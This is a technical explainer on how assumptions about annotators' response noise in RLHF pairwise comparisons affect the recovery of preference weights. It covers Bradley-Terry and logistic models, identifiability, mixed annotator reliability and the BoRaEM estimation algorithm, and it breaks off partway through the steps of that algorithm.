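# Noisy annotators: how assumptions about a person's response noise affect what comparisons reveal about their preferences

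## How noisy comparisons are turned into value weights

Preference learning infers what people value from the choices they make. In AI development, these choices are usually comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same request and says which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect thousands of these comparisons, fit a statistical model to them, and then train a language model towards the answers that the fitted model scores highly. People do not choose consistently, so the statistical model has to include an assumption about their inconsistency, which statisticians call noise. Depending on that assumption, the same choices can either determine how much a person cares about accuracy relative to brevity or be compatible with quite different values.

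### Why developers ask for comparisons, and why people contradict themselves

Developers can check a maths answer against a key, but they have no key for which of two poems is better or which explanation is clearer. Lambert explains in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that asking about pairs is practical in such cases because people can tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves. Annotation forms often let people grade the difference ("much better", "slightly better", a tie), but according to Lambert almost everyone who trains on the data reduces each judgement to one chosen and one rejected answer. A single record then doesn't show how close the choice was, which can be inferred only from the pattern over many choices.

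That pattern includes a good deal of self-contradiction. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a preprint on assistants that remember their users, ten annotators rejudged 75 pairs of answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, with 74% agreement where they had first said "much better" and 59% where they had said "slightly better", though the "slightly" group held only 29 pairs. In a larger test, reported in *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

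The two results are closer than they look. Keswani and colleagues count departures from a person's own usual answer, whereas the preprint counts agreement between two occasions. Someone who picks the same favourite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, will agree with themselves at a rate of 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. So the preprint's annotators behaved roughly like people who depart from their usual answer one time in five, at the top of the range for the kidney choices. (Only roughly, since some pairs are harder than others, and a second answer of "about the same" did not count as agreement.)

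Some of this noise comes from lapses. Keswani and colleagues mention fatigue and wandering attention, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds time pressure and ambiguity. Some people may also have no settled preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a 2026 position paper by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, cites the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues were only weakly related to the answers they gave months later. The paper also cites psychologists' evidence that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever considerations are salient at the time.

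Ghafouri and colleagues do not conclude that the variation is useless. An annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and training on that preference can be defensible. They object that the usual statistical models do not distinguish this annotator from one who has no preference, or from one whose answers follow the wording or order of the options. The formulas below assume that there is a preference to recover.

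### From values to choice probabilities

Suppose that each answer has measurable attributes and that each attribute adds to the answer's value in proportion to its amount. The value weights are the numbers that say how much. With weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and with attribute levels a₁, a₂ for answer A and b₁, b₂ for answer B:

value of A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

reward gap between A and B = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

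Economists call the reward gap the utility difference. A noiseless person would choose A whenever the gap is positive. A random utility model adds a random error to each value, and the person chooses the option with the higher total:

choose A if value of A + error of A > value of B + error of B

A therefore wins when the reward gap is larger than the error of B minus the error of A, and how often that happens depends on the distribution of the errors. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the two standard choices. Normal errors give a choice probability that follows the cumulative normal curve. The alternative is the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. When the two errors are independent Gumbel draws with the same spread, their difference follows the logistic distribution, and the probability has a simple form:

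chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−precision × reward gap))

Sun and colleagues put the popularity of the logistic version down to a better empirical fit and to mathematical convenience. The convenience shows as soon as one takes log odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B:

log odds = ln(chance of A / chance of B) = precision × reward gap

Precision is one divided by the scale of the Gumbel errors, so high precision means little noise. At precision zero the person chooses at random, and as precision grows the person picks the better answer almost every time. Precision is also called rationality, inverse temperature, scale or competence. The formula makes the shared-noise assumption that a person's precision is the same for all comparisons, easy or hard.

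The Bradley-Terry model is the special case where precision equals one, so the log odds equal the reward gap. In its older notation, each option has a positive strength, and the probability of choosing A over B is strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B). An option's value is the logarithm of its strength.

### An annotator who values accuracy and brevity

For an annotator who judges answers by accuracy (weight 2) and brevity (weight 1) and whose precision is 1, the formula gives the following choice rates.

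| Answer A, compared with answer B | Reward gap | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| One unit more accurate, equally brief | 2 | 88% |
| One unit briefer, equally accurate | 1 | 73% |
| One unit more accurate, one unit less brief | 2 − 1 = 1 | 73% |
| One unit more accurate, two units less brief | 2 − 2 = 0 | 50% |
| One unit more accurate and one unit briefer | 2 + 1 = 3 | 95% |

A researcher who sees only the choices can work backwards to the weights by taking the log odds of each rate. A rate of 88% has log odds of ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99, and a rate of 73% has log odds of ln(0.73/0.27) = 0.99. The exact rates, 88.08% and 73.11%, give 2 and 1, which are the annotator's weights. Comparing the percentages directly would be misleading, because 88 is only a fifth more than 73 while accuracy counts twice as much as brevity.

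Noise helps the researcher compare the two attributes here. A noiseless version of this annotator would always choose the more accurate answer in one comparison and the briefer answer in the other, which would show that both attributes are good but not which matters more. To learn that, the researcher would have to find the trade-off at which the annotator's choice changes.

The table can also be used to test the model. The weights from its first two rows predict that the annotator will choose the more accurate answer 73% of the time when the other answer is shorter. If the annotator chose it only 60% of the time, something in the model would be wrong. The attributes might not simply add up, or trade-offs might be harder to judge than plain improvements, which would make the choices noisier.

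Real comparisons vary many attributes at once, and nobody repeats each one hundreds of times, so the researcher uses logistic regression to find the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* credits A. Springall with this version of the model, in which the log of an option's strength is a weighted sum of its attributes. Keswani and colleagues apply it to one person at a time, with 60 kidney choices per session and eight patient attributes, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependants. In one run on twelve features of the answers, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fits a single set of weights for all participants, which predicts the choices of people outside the training data with 72.8% accuracy.

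That preprint fitted the weights only to the 291 pairs with "much better" judgements, because the "slightly better" ones had proved so inconsistent. The choice is understandable, but under a random utility model a small reward gap should produce inconsistent answers, so leaving out the close calls will tend to make people look more precise than they are.

### Where the model comes from

Psychologists had the idea first. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. Because an observer judges the same pair differently on successive occasions, he described each specimen's effect on the observer as a normal distribution around a typical value, and his general equation gives each specimen its own spread. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the logistic model that bears their names in 1952.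 Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* later listed food technology, marketing research and sport as the most notable fields of application. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same choice probabilities from an axiom about how people choose from sets of options. Economists know the model through McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). He later recalled in ACCESS Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak to make choice probabilities depend on the attributes of each option, such as its cost.

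Gumbel errors are thus only one way to derive the formula, so a good fit to data does not prove that anyone's errors have a Gumbel distribution. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects several other derivations.

These authors also disagreed about the source of the randomness. Thurstone, writing about a single observer, attributed it to fluctuations in that person's impressions. McFadden attributed it to differences in taste across a population. Sun and colleagues likewise treat each annotator's answer as fixed, so the randomness comes from which annotator gets the question. The formula is the same in each case, but when the randomness comes from differences between people, "noise" includes honest disagreement. Thurstone thought his law could safely be extended from one observer to a group only if the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular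 features of a specimen. The noise that matters for learning one person's weights is the variation within that person.

### How reward models use the formula today

Most developers no longer pick the attributes by hand. They train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers to requests and forms its own attributes during training. For each recorded pair, the training program subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's, puts the difference through the logistic formula, and adjusts the network to make the recorded choice more probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. A language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly.

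Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate network and uses the language model's own probabilities instead. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it much more probable than it was under the starting model. The difference between two answers' implicit rewards goes into the same logistic formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this changes how the reward is represented but does not settle whose preferences it stands for.

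Neither method, in its standard version, estimates anyone's precision. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, a preprint, report that researchers typically fix it at one value across annotators and comparisons. They object that biases and time pressure make some judgements less reliable than others. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), another preprint, gives each annotator personal values for the answers but still assumes that all annotators' Gumbel errors have the same scale. If precision really is constant, the number chosen for it doesn't matter because, as Sun and colleagues note, a constant noise scale can be absorbed into the values. Choices depend only on precision multiplied by weights, so fixing precision causes problems when it actually varies.

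### Unlimited data and finite samples

A person's weights are identified, in the statistical sense, if under stated assumptions unlimited data of a given kind would leave only one possible value for them. An estimate from a finite sample can still differ from that value, and more annotation reduces this error. If the weights are not identified, more data of the same kind would still leave more than one possible value, so learning them requires a different kind of data or a further assumption.

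With unlimited comparisons, the annotator above would show log odds of exactly 2 and 1, which identify the weights once the researcher has set precision at one. They do not identify the overall level of the values, because adding 5 to the value of every answer leaves every reward gap and choice rate the same. *ResponseRank* (2025) states the general result for a fixed list of items under the Bradley-Terry model: comparisons identify the values up to an added constant, provided that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. If people compare code only with other code, for example, their choices cannot place a program and a poem on the same scale.

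Suppose the researcher has only ten answers to the accuracy question. If the annotator picks the more accurate answer nine times, the estimated weight is ln(9/1) = 2.2. If the count is eight, the estimate is 1.4. Ten out of ten gives no finite estimate, and this happens in 28% of such samples when the true rate is 88%. With a hundred answers, the standard error falls to about 0.31 for the accuracy weight and 0.23 for the brevity weight. The larger weight is harder to measure because, near 100%, a small change in the observed rate means a large change in the log odds. Thurstone had already compared the number of unknowns with the number of observed proportions to see whether a solution existed. He then separately worked out how much trust each proportion deserved, warning that rates of 99% and 55% are not equally reliable.

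RLHF collects few comparisons per answer. Sun and colleagues contrast it with a public leaderboard on which people compared 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times, or over 26,000 comparisons per chatbot. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers yield N/2 comparisons, while the number needed to estimate N separate values grows at least as fast as N log N. The method can work only because answers share attributes. A judgement about one pair is evidence about the weight of an attribute such as accuracy, and through that weight about every other pair. The sample then has to determine a set of weights, or the parameters of a network, and the number of comparisons this takes depends on how noisy the annotators are.

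## What it means to give a person one noise level

Giving a person a single precision assumes five things about how that person judges: the noise has the same shape in every comparison, it has the same spread, it doesn't lean towards the first answer or the second, each comparison gets a fresh draw independent of the others, and none of this changes during a session. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) combine most of this into one formal assumption in *The Missing Coefficients*, a preprint on tailoring language models to individual users. They assume that a user has one set of value weights and one temperature (one divided by precision), that these determine the chance of every choice, and that the labels are otherwise independent.

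### Shape, spread and lean

The shape of the noise determines how quickly mistakes become rarer as the reward gap grows. The logistic formula assumes the same curve whether the annotator is comparing poems or proofs.

Equal spread means that when one option is worth 1 more than the other, the person picks it equally often whether the gap comes from accuracy, brevity or a mixture of gains and losses. At precision 1, they pick it 73% of the time. The kidney choices described earlier give some reason to doubt this assumption, because people changed their answers more often when each patient had several advantages over the other (though those pairs may also have been closer in value).

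Whether the noise has equal spread across pairs also depends on how the researcher measures the gap. Shen and colleagues divide the attribute differences in each pair by the largest of them, which keeps their proportions but discards their size. Their model then predicts the same choice rate for an answer that is three units more accurate as for one that is one unit more accurate. In the original units, the noise is three times as wide in the first case. So a constant temperature in their model corresponds to a precision that varies across pairs in the usual one.

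The formula has no term for a lean. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, a preprint, adds one:

log odds = lean + precision × reward gap

The lean covers effects of order, habit and salience. Xing looked for it in an older experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. With the true difference held fixed, each extra second spent looking at a bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step of true difference. People may look longer at the bar they are already about to choose.

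Suppose the annotator with weights of 2 for accuracy and 1 for brevity also leans by 1 towards whichever answer comes first. The annotator picks the more accurate answer 95% of the time when it comes first and 73% when it comes second. A researcher who pools the two orders sees 84% and infers an accuracy weight of 1.67. The inferred brevity weight is 0.80, so both weights shrink but their ratio barely changes. A researcher who records the order can estimate the lean and remove it.

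Shen and colleagues, whose users are mostly simulated by language models, take another route. They put each pair to the simulated user in both orders and keep only the verdicts that agree. If the two verdicts are independent draws, the odds of a retained choice are the product of the odds in each order:

e^(gap + lean) × e^(gap − lean) = e^(2 × gap)

The lean cancels exactly, but the apparent precision doubles, since the filter has thrown out the visible inconsistency.

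Swapping the order can't remove a bias towards a feature of the answers themselves. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on crowdworkers, describes an earlier model in which some choices depend on the reward gap and the rest depend on irrelevant features such as screen position or background design. That model works when the researcher knows which features are irrelevant. Xing notes that a habitual preference for concise answers fits into Bradley-Terry scores, where it looks the same as valuing concision. The brevity weight of 1 could partly reflect such a habit, and no number of choices of this kind would reveal it.

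### A shared distribution is not a shared draw

Two comparisons can have the same noise distribution and still have independent errors, in the way that two throws of the same die are independent. A mood breaks the independence because a single throw then affects many answers. (A mood that makes every answer seem better by the same amount cancels out of the reward gap. The trouble comes from moods that change how much one attribute counts.)

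Suppose the annotator's accuracy weight is 3 on strict days and 1 on lenient days, with equal numbers of each. Over many days, the more accurate answer wins 84% of the time on every accuracy question. If the researcher asks 100 such questions in one session and treats the answers as independent, the standard error is under 4 percentage points. But sessions cluster around 95% or 73%. Asking another thousand questions on the same day would only measure that day's weight more exactly. To learn the annotator's usual weights, the researcher has to ask questions on other days too.

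Assuming one noise level also causes errors when a person's precision drifts. Suppose an annotator's weights on accuracy and brevity stay at 2 and 1, but precision falls from 1.5 in the first half of a session to 0.5 in the second as the annotator tires. If both halves contain the same mix of questions, the pooled choice rates imply weights of 1.67 and 0.94, a ratio of 1.8 instead of 2. If the accuracy questions fill the first half and the brevity questions fill the second, the log odds are 3 and 0.5, and accuracy seems to matter six times as much as brevity. Shuffling the questions avoids most of this error.

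Repeated questions can show which premise has failed if some are repeated within a session and others in later sessions. Fresh noise lowers agreement equally in both cases, while moods and slow changes lower it only between sessions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated its pairs only after three days, so its 68% agreement reflects both momentary slips and any change of mood or taste. The question applies to ordinary annotators as well as careless ones, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that the typical annotator in two collections of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, regularly treated similar prompts inconsistently.

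### Precision and weights appear only as a product

Even if all five premises hold and the data is unlimited, the researcher still can't find the annotator's weights, because two different annotators can make exactly the same choices. One has weights of 2 for accuracy and 1 for brevity, with precision 1. The other cares half as much about both, with weights of 1 and 0.5, but has precision 2.

| Answer A, compared with answer B | Log odds with weights (2, 1), precision 1 | Log odds with weights (1, 0.5), precision 2 | Chance of choosing A |
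|---|---|---|---|
| One unit more accurate | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 88% |
| One unit briefer | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 73% |
| One unit more accurate, one unit less brief | 1 × (2 − 1) = 1 | 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 | 73% |
| One unit more accurate, two units less brief | 1 × (2 − 2) = 0 | 2 × (1 − 1) = 0 | 50% |

No further row would separate them. Multiplying every weight by some positive number c multiplies every reward gap by c, and dividing precision by c cancels the change:

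(precision / c) × (c × reward gap) = precision × reward gap

Economists have long known that a choice model estimates only the product of scale and weights. Hess and Rose make this point in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, where they write that setting the scale to one is just another way of saying it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), a preprint, shows that preference data also leave the joint scale of reward and noise undetermined when the errors are normal rather than logistic.

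Researchers therefore choose a convention. The Bradley-Terry convention gives our annotator weights of 2 and 1 with a precision of 1. Shen and colleagues require the weights to add up to one, which gives 2/3 and 1/3 with a precision of 3. Both conventions describe the same behaviour, and neither precision measures how careful the annotator is.

### What the choices still determine

The ratio of the weights survives, because precision cancels when one product is divided by another:

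(precision × accuracy weight) / (precision × brevity weight) = accuracy weight / brevity weight

For the annotator in the table, this ratio is 2 under either description, so one unit of accuracy is worth two units of brevity. If one of the attributes is a price, the same division gives how much a person would pay for an improvement, which is why economists can report willingness to pay without knowing anyone's precision. Ratios of reward gaps are also the same under either description, for the same reason, so the researcher can learn that the step from answer C to answer B is twice as large as the step from B to A.

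The comparisons have to vary the attributes separately. If every more accurate answer is also one unit longer, the choices determine only the difference between the two weights. Weights of (2, 1), (3, 2) and (1, 0) would all predict a 73% chance of choosing the more accurate answer.

Any positive precision preserves the ranking of the options, because multiplying a gap by a positive number can't change its sign. Assuming that precision is positive means assuming that people usually choose the option they value more. Shejole and colleagues allow negative precision for hostile workers, who tend to pick the worse option. Their formula then gives the same probabilities if the signs of all rewards and all workers' precisions are flipped together, so we need an outside assumption, such as that most workers are honest, to tell which end of the ranking is better.

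For some purposes, the ratios between a person's weights are enough. Shen and colleagues train one model for each attribute of a text and blend the models in proportion to a user's estimated weights, so the overall strength of the user's feelings doesn't affect the blend. After 100 comparisons, simulated users preferred the personalised blend to an equal blend in 92% of decided cases for radiology summaries, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories.

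The scale of the fitted reward matters when the reward is weighed against something else. RLHF usually subtracts a penalty from the reward when the language model moves away from its starting point, and doubling every reward has the same effect on the trained model as halving that penalty. A developer who treats the fitted scale as a measure of how much each annotator cares will therefore let the model move further for a steady annotator than for an erratic one, even if both care equally.

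Comparing an annotator's fitted weights over time raises the same ambiguity. If the weights are 2 and 1 on Monday and 1 and 0.5 on Friday, the annotator may now care less about both attributes or may just be tired. If Friday's weights are instead 2 and 0.5, the trade-off between the attributes has changed, which a change in precision can't explain.

### Why mistakes carry information

Noise hides the scale of a person's values, but the annotator's mistakes also revealed that accuracy counts for more than brevity. Mistakes can even reveal which action would be better for a person. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example with a gamble. A safe action is worth 0. A risky action has a 50% chance of a win and a 50% chance of a loss worth −10. If the win is worth 11, the gamble has an expected value of 0.5 and is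 better than the safe action. If the win is worth 9, its expected value is −0.5 and the safe action is better. In both cases, somebody who compares the outcomes without error will prefer the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, so the researcher can't learn whether the gamble is worth taking even from infinitely many of these answers.

With logistic noise they can. At a precision of 0.1, the person picks the safe outcome over the loss 73% of the time. The person picks the win over the safe outcome 75% of the time if the win is worth 11, and 71% if it is worth 9. The researcher doesn't need to know the precision. If the win beats the safe outcome more often than the safe outcome beats the loss, the win is further from zero and the gamble is worth taking. (In practice it would take around 4,000 answers to each question before the difference between 75% and 73% reached two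 standard errors.)

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove a starker version. One action has an unknown positive value and the other is worth zero. A perfectly rational person always takes the first action, so their choices reveal nothing about how valuable it is. Someone with logistic noise, which reward-learning researchers call Boltzmann noise, takes it more often the more valuable it is. If their precision is known, as the proof assumes, the choice rate determines the value. If it isn't, one rate is not enough, because a rate of 88% fits a value of 2 with precision 1 just as well as a value of 1 with precision 2. The gamble example avoids this problem because it has two choice rates to compare.

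*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extends the contrast to comparisons between sequences of actions. Unlimited comparisons with Boltzmann noise of known precision determine the reward of every possible step, including its scale. Noiseless comparisons can never determine the scale, and in some environments they cannot rule out any change to the rewards that preserves their order and the zero point.

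Comparisons reveal less about a person's values when their choices are too noisy, but also when they are not noisy enough. At precision 5, the annotator with weights 2 and 1 would pick the less accurate answer about once in 22,000 comparisons, so an ordinary dataset would contain no such mistakes to learn from. When Chan and colleagues simulated people acting in small random environments, an observer who knew the correct noise model learned more from moderately noisy behaviour than from perfect behaviour.

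Researchers can also learn how strong a preference is without noise. If an annotator never errs, they can look for the trade-off at which the choice changes, and comparisons between gambles work similarly. Knox and colleagues propose that people often judge whether a decision was good, whatever its outcome. Someone who does this would rate the risky action above the safe one when a win is worth 11, even after seeing it lose, and would reverse the rating when a win is worth 9. In a delivery game that supplied 1,812 preferences from 50 people, this model predicted the choices better than one based only on the rewards collected. The argument that noise is necessary therefore applies to people who compare a limited set of outcomes.

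### Is the recovered strength an artefact?

A sceptic can object that the inferred strength of preference comes from the researcher's assumption about noise. The choices supply only error rates. The assumed noise distribution converts those rates into reward gaps, and a different distribution would give different gaps. With normal noise, for instance, our annotator's rates of 88% and 73% imply a weight ratio of 1.9 instead of 2.

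Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their result relies heavily on the precise structure of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of the gaps between answers. One such kind is a constant flip rate. Suppose the annotator always sees which answer is better but presses the wrong button in 12% of comparisons. They then choose the better answer 88% of the time whether the gap is large or small, so their error rate can't be used to infer how strongly they prefer it.

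People's errors are not all like that. In the experiment with rotated bars, the experimenter had set the true differences, so Xing could check choices against them. The pooled choices followed a logistic curve that rose from about 76% correct at the smallest difference to about 97% at the largest. Errors can therefore depend on the size of a gap, at least when people judge angles, but this doesn't show that they depend on how much people care.

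Assuming the wrong kind of error can make estimates of a person's preferences much worse. Chan and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or biased in other ways, and had an observer treat them as merely noisy. The observer's estimates were sometimes worse than its initial guess, made before seeing any behaviour. An observer who assumed the right kind of bias often did much better, even with the wrong amount.

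One test of the annotator's weight ratio doesn't depend on the logistic curve. If accuracy counts twice as much as brevity, the annotator should split evenly between two responses when one is a unit more accurate and the other is two units briefer. The two responses then have equal reward, and independent errors from the same distribution favour neither, whatever that distribution is. An even split at this trade-off would support the ratio of 2, while one at a different trade-off would count against it.

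The objection is harder to answer when it concerns the spread of the noise instead of its shape. Suppose an annotator picks the answer without a typo 95% of the time and the answer with sounder medical advice 70% of the time. The log odds are 2.9 and 0.8, so under the shared-noise assumption avoiding a typo is worth more than three times as much as the better advice. A more natural explanation is that typos are easier to see than unsound advice. The researcher can test this by pairing sounder advice that contains a typo with weaker advice that doesn't, and pointing out both differences. The shared-noise model predicts that the annotator will take the sounder advice only 11% of the time. If the annotator usually takes it, the original error rates reflected how easy each difference was to notice, and the strengths inferred from them were an artefact.

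## Annotators who share values but differ in noise

RLHF datasets combine the answers of many people, some more careful than others. Suppose every annotator gives accuracy a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of 1, but half have a precision of 2 and half have a precision of 0.5. (In one perceptual task, people differed even more, by a factor of six.) A researcher who pools their answers without recording who gave them will get the weights wrong, even with unlimited data.

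### What pooling does to the weights

| Answer A, compared with answer B | Reward gap | Choose A at precision 2 | Choose A at precision 0.5 | Pooled rate | Log odds of pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit briefer | 1 | 88% | 62% | 75% | 1.11 |
| One unit more accurate | 2 | 98% | 73% | 86% | 1.79 |

Pooling makes accuracy seem to count 1.6 times as much as brevity instead of twice as much. The annotator whose precision fell during a session caused the same kind of error. Pooling averages the two groups' percentages. The careful annotators' rate has little room to rise above 88%, so at larger gaps nearly all the remaining mistakes come from the noisy half. For very small gaps, the pooled choices look like those of one person with a precision of 1.25, the average of 2 and 0.5. At a gap of 4, the apparent precision is 0.69, and it keeps falling towards 0.5 as the gap grows.

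The order of the two gaps is still right. Everybody picks the better answer more than half the time, and more often when the gap is larger, so the same is true of the average rate. This holds for any mixture of positive precisions, as long as the same mixture answers every question. If the noisy annotators get all the accuracy questions and the careful ones get all the brevity questions, the log odds are 0.5 × 2 = 1 for accuracy and 2 × 1 = 2 for brevity, so brevity seems to matter twice as much as accuracy.

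Even with an equal mixture, the weights fitted to the pooled data can rank a new pair of answers wrongly. Suppose one answer is one unit more accurate than another but 1.8 units less brief. Its true advantage is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, so both kinds of annotator would usually choose it. With the fitted weights, its advantage is 1.79 − 1.8 × 1.11 = −0.21, so it ranks lower.

If the researcher has recorded who answered, they can calculate the log odds separately for each group. These are 4 and 2 for the careful annotators and 1 and 0.5 for the noisy ones, so the ratio is 2 in both groups. But one annotator rarely answers enough questions for a separate estimate, so the researcher has to estimate everyone's precision together with the common weights and decide what kind of mistakes an unreliable annotator makes.

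### Errors that fade and errors that don't

An annotator with low precision makes fewer mistakes as the gap grows. Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues introduced in 2013, describes unreliability differently. Its annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, but some share of their labels come out reversed. Shejole and colleagues give its formula, which in terms of the flip rate is:

chance of choosing A = (1 − flip rate) / (1 + e^(−gap)) + flip rate / (1 + e^(gap))

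However obvious the better answer is, the annotator misses it at least as often as the flip rate.

| Reward gap | Choose the better answer: precision 0.5, no flips | Choose the better answer: precision 1, flip rate 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 56% |
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 73% | 69% |
| 4 | 88% | 74% |
| 8 | 98% | 75% |

When the options are close in value, the two annotators are almost impossible to tell apart. For small gaps, a flip rate of f has the same effect as a precision of 1 − 2f, which is 0.5 here. The difference between the two predictions would take nearly 20,000 answers to reach two standard errors at a gap of 1, but only about 40 at a gap of 4. To distinguish the annotators, the researcher therefore needs questions known to be easy, either because other annotators nearly always agree on them or because the right answer is known.

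Low precision shrinks both of an annotator's fitted weights by the same factor, so accuracy still counts twice as much as brevity. Flips change that ratio, and a flip rate of 25% lowers it to 1.7, with fitted weights of 0.80 for accuracy and 0.47 for brevity. Much smaller flip rates also matter on easy questions. If somebody with a precision of 1 presses the wrong button 5% of the time, fitting a model without flips gives a precision of 0.89 from questions with a gap of 1 and 0.66 from questions with a gap of 4.

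In the preprint *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) tested a method that estimates each annotator's precision. They simulated three reliable annotators and a fourth who reversed some answers at random. The fourth annotator's estimated precision settled at about zero when half of the answers were reversed, and was slightly positive when a quarter were. The method did not estimate a flip rate, so it treated the reversals as low precision.

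The two descriptions match exactly in three cases. A flip rate of 0% corresponds to a precision of 1, a flip rate of 50% to a precision of 0, and a flip rate of 100% to a precision of −1, which describes a consistently hostile annotator.

### When the choices determine everyone's precision

Researchers have estimated annotators' reliability from their answers for a long time. Dawid and Skene published a method for observers' error rates in 1979. For comparisons, Jin and colleagues proposed in 2020 that each annotator should have a precision of their own, positive or negative, in either a logistic or a normal model. Their normal version extends Thurstone's:

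chance of choosing A = Φ(precision × reward gap / √2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, and √2 is the standard deviation of the difference between two independent standard normal errors.

Whether such estimates are unique depends on which annotators judge which items. Suppose Ann compares two poems and her choices have log odds of 2, while Ben compares two programs and his have log odds of 1. The poems may be twice as far apart in value as the programs, or the gaps may be equal and Ben half as precise. More answers from each of them to the same question would not tell us which. But if Ben also compares the poems and his choices have log odds of 1, he must be half as precise as Ann, and the programs must be as far apart as the poems.

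Hosseini and colleagues prove that links of this kind are enough, under two conditions. A chain of comparisons has to connect every item with every other, counting only comparisons by annotators whose precision isn't zero. A chain of shared comparisons also has to connect all these annotators, and each shared comparison has to be between items of unequal value. Any two sets of rewards and precisions that predict the same choices are then related by

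new reward = a × old reward + b

new precision = old precision / a

where a can be any number except zero.

The proof uses the fact that unlimited data determine precision × reward gap for every annotator and every pair they judge. Any alternative set of rewards that fits the data must therefore multiply all the gaps Ann judged by one factor and all the gaps Ben judged by one factor, which may differ from Ann's. If they share a pair, the two factors must be equal, because that pair has only one gap. The chain of annotators extends this to everyone, and adding up the gaps along a chain of items gives the formula.

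The result can hold even when two annotators have no comparison in common. Suppose Ann compares A with B and B with C, and Ben compares only A with C. Ann's two log odds add up to her precision times the gap in value between A and C. Ben's log odds equal his precision times the same gap, so dividing her total by his log odds gives the ratio of her precision to his. Sharing a single item is not enough. If Ann compares only A with B and Ben compares only B with C, either gap can change without affecting the other, so their answers don't determine the ratio.

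A shared reward function can link annotators who have seen no items in common. If value is a weighted sum of attributes and one extra unit of accuracy produces log odds of 2 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben, Ann is four times as precise as Ben, even if they judged different answers. The link fails if Ann's pairs differ only in accuracy and Ben's only in brevity. In their main experiments, Hosseini and colleagues give every annotator different pairs and rely on a shared neural network to link the annotators. They say that their theorem doesn't cover this case. A network can be flexible enough to fit each annotator's items separately, and then sharing it doesn't guarantee a link between them.

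### Getting the ranking the right way up

The factor a can be negative, which reverses the whole ranking. Assuming that most annotators are honest rules this out, but an algorithm doesn't apply that assumption automatically. Hosseini and colleagues found that the starting values determine whether it does.

Their method starts by giving every item the same reward and every annotator the same small positive precision. The first step is then an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, which follows the majority. Once the rewards differ between items, the precisions of annotators who agree with them rise, and those of annotators who oppose them fall below zero. If the rewards instead start at large random values, the annotators who happen to agree with those values gain influence first. The table gives the share of 200 simulated runs in which the learned reward ranked items in the right direction, meaning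 its correlation with the true reward was above 0.5.

| Annotators | Rewards start equal | Rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one answering at random | 100% | 18% |
| Three reliable, one hostile | 100% | 36% |
| One reliable, three hostile | 0% | 62.5% |

One experiment with ten annotators covered all 66 mixtures of reliable, random and hostile annotators. When the method started from equal rewards, it was right in about 99% of runs if reliable annotators outnumbered hostile ones, and near chance if the two were equal in number.

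### How BoRaEM works

Shejole and colleagues estimate rewards and precisions for a fixed list of items. Their algorithm, BoRaEM, combines the Boltzmann-rational choice model with expectation-maximisation, a general method that alternates between filling in unobserved quantities and re-estimating the parameters. Ordinary logistic regression doesn't work here because precision and reward multiply each other, so the likelihood has no single peak. The steps are as follows.

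1. Set every item's reward to zero and every worker's precision to 0.8.
2. For each comparison, compute the log odds η that the current estimates give to the recorded choice, and a weight κ = tanh(η/2) / (2η), which is 1/4 when η is zero. With these weights, a parabola can stand in for the logarithm of the logistic curve, and the next two steps become simple equations.
3. Hold the precisions fixed and solve a system of linear equations for the rewards. Each win counts for an item, and each loss against it, in proportion to the worker's precision. A random clicker has no influence, and a hostile worker's vote for an item counts against it.
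4. Hold the rewards fixed and update each worker's precision, where d is the reward of the chosen item minus the reward of the rejected one:

   precision = (sum of d) / (2 × sum of κd²)
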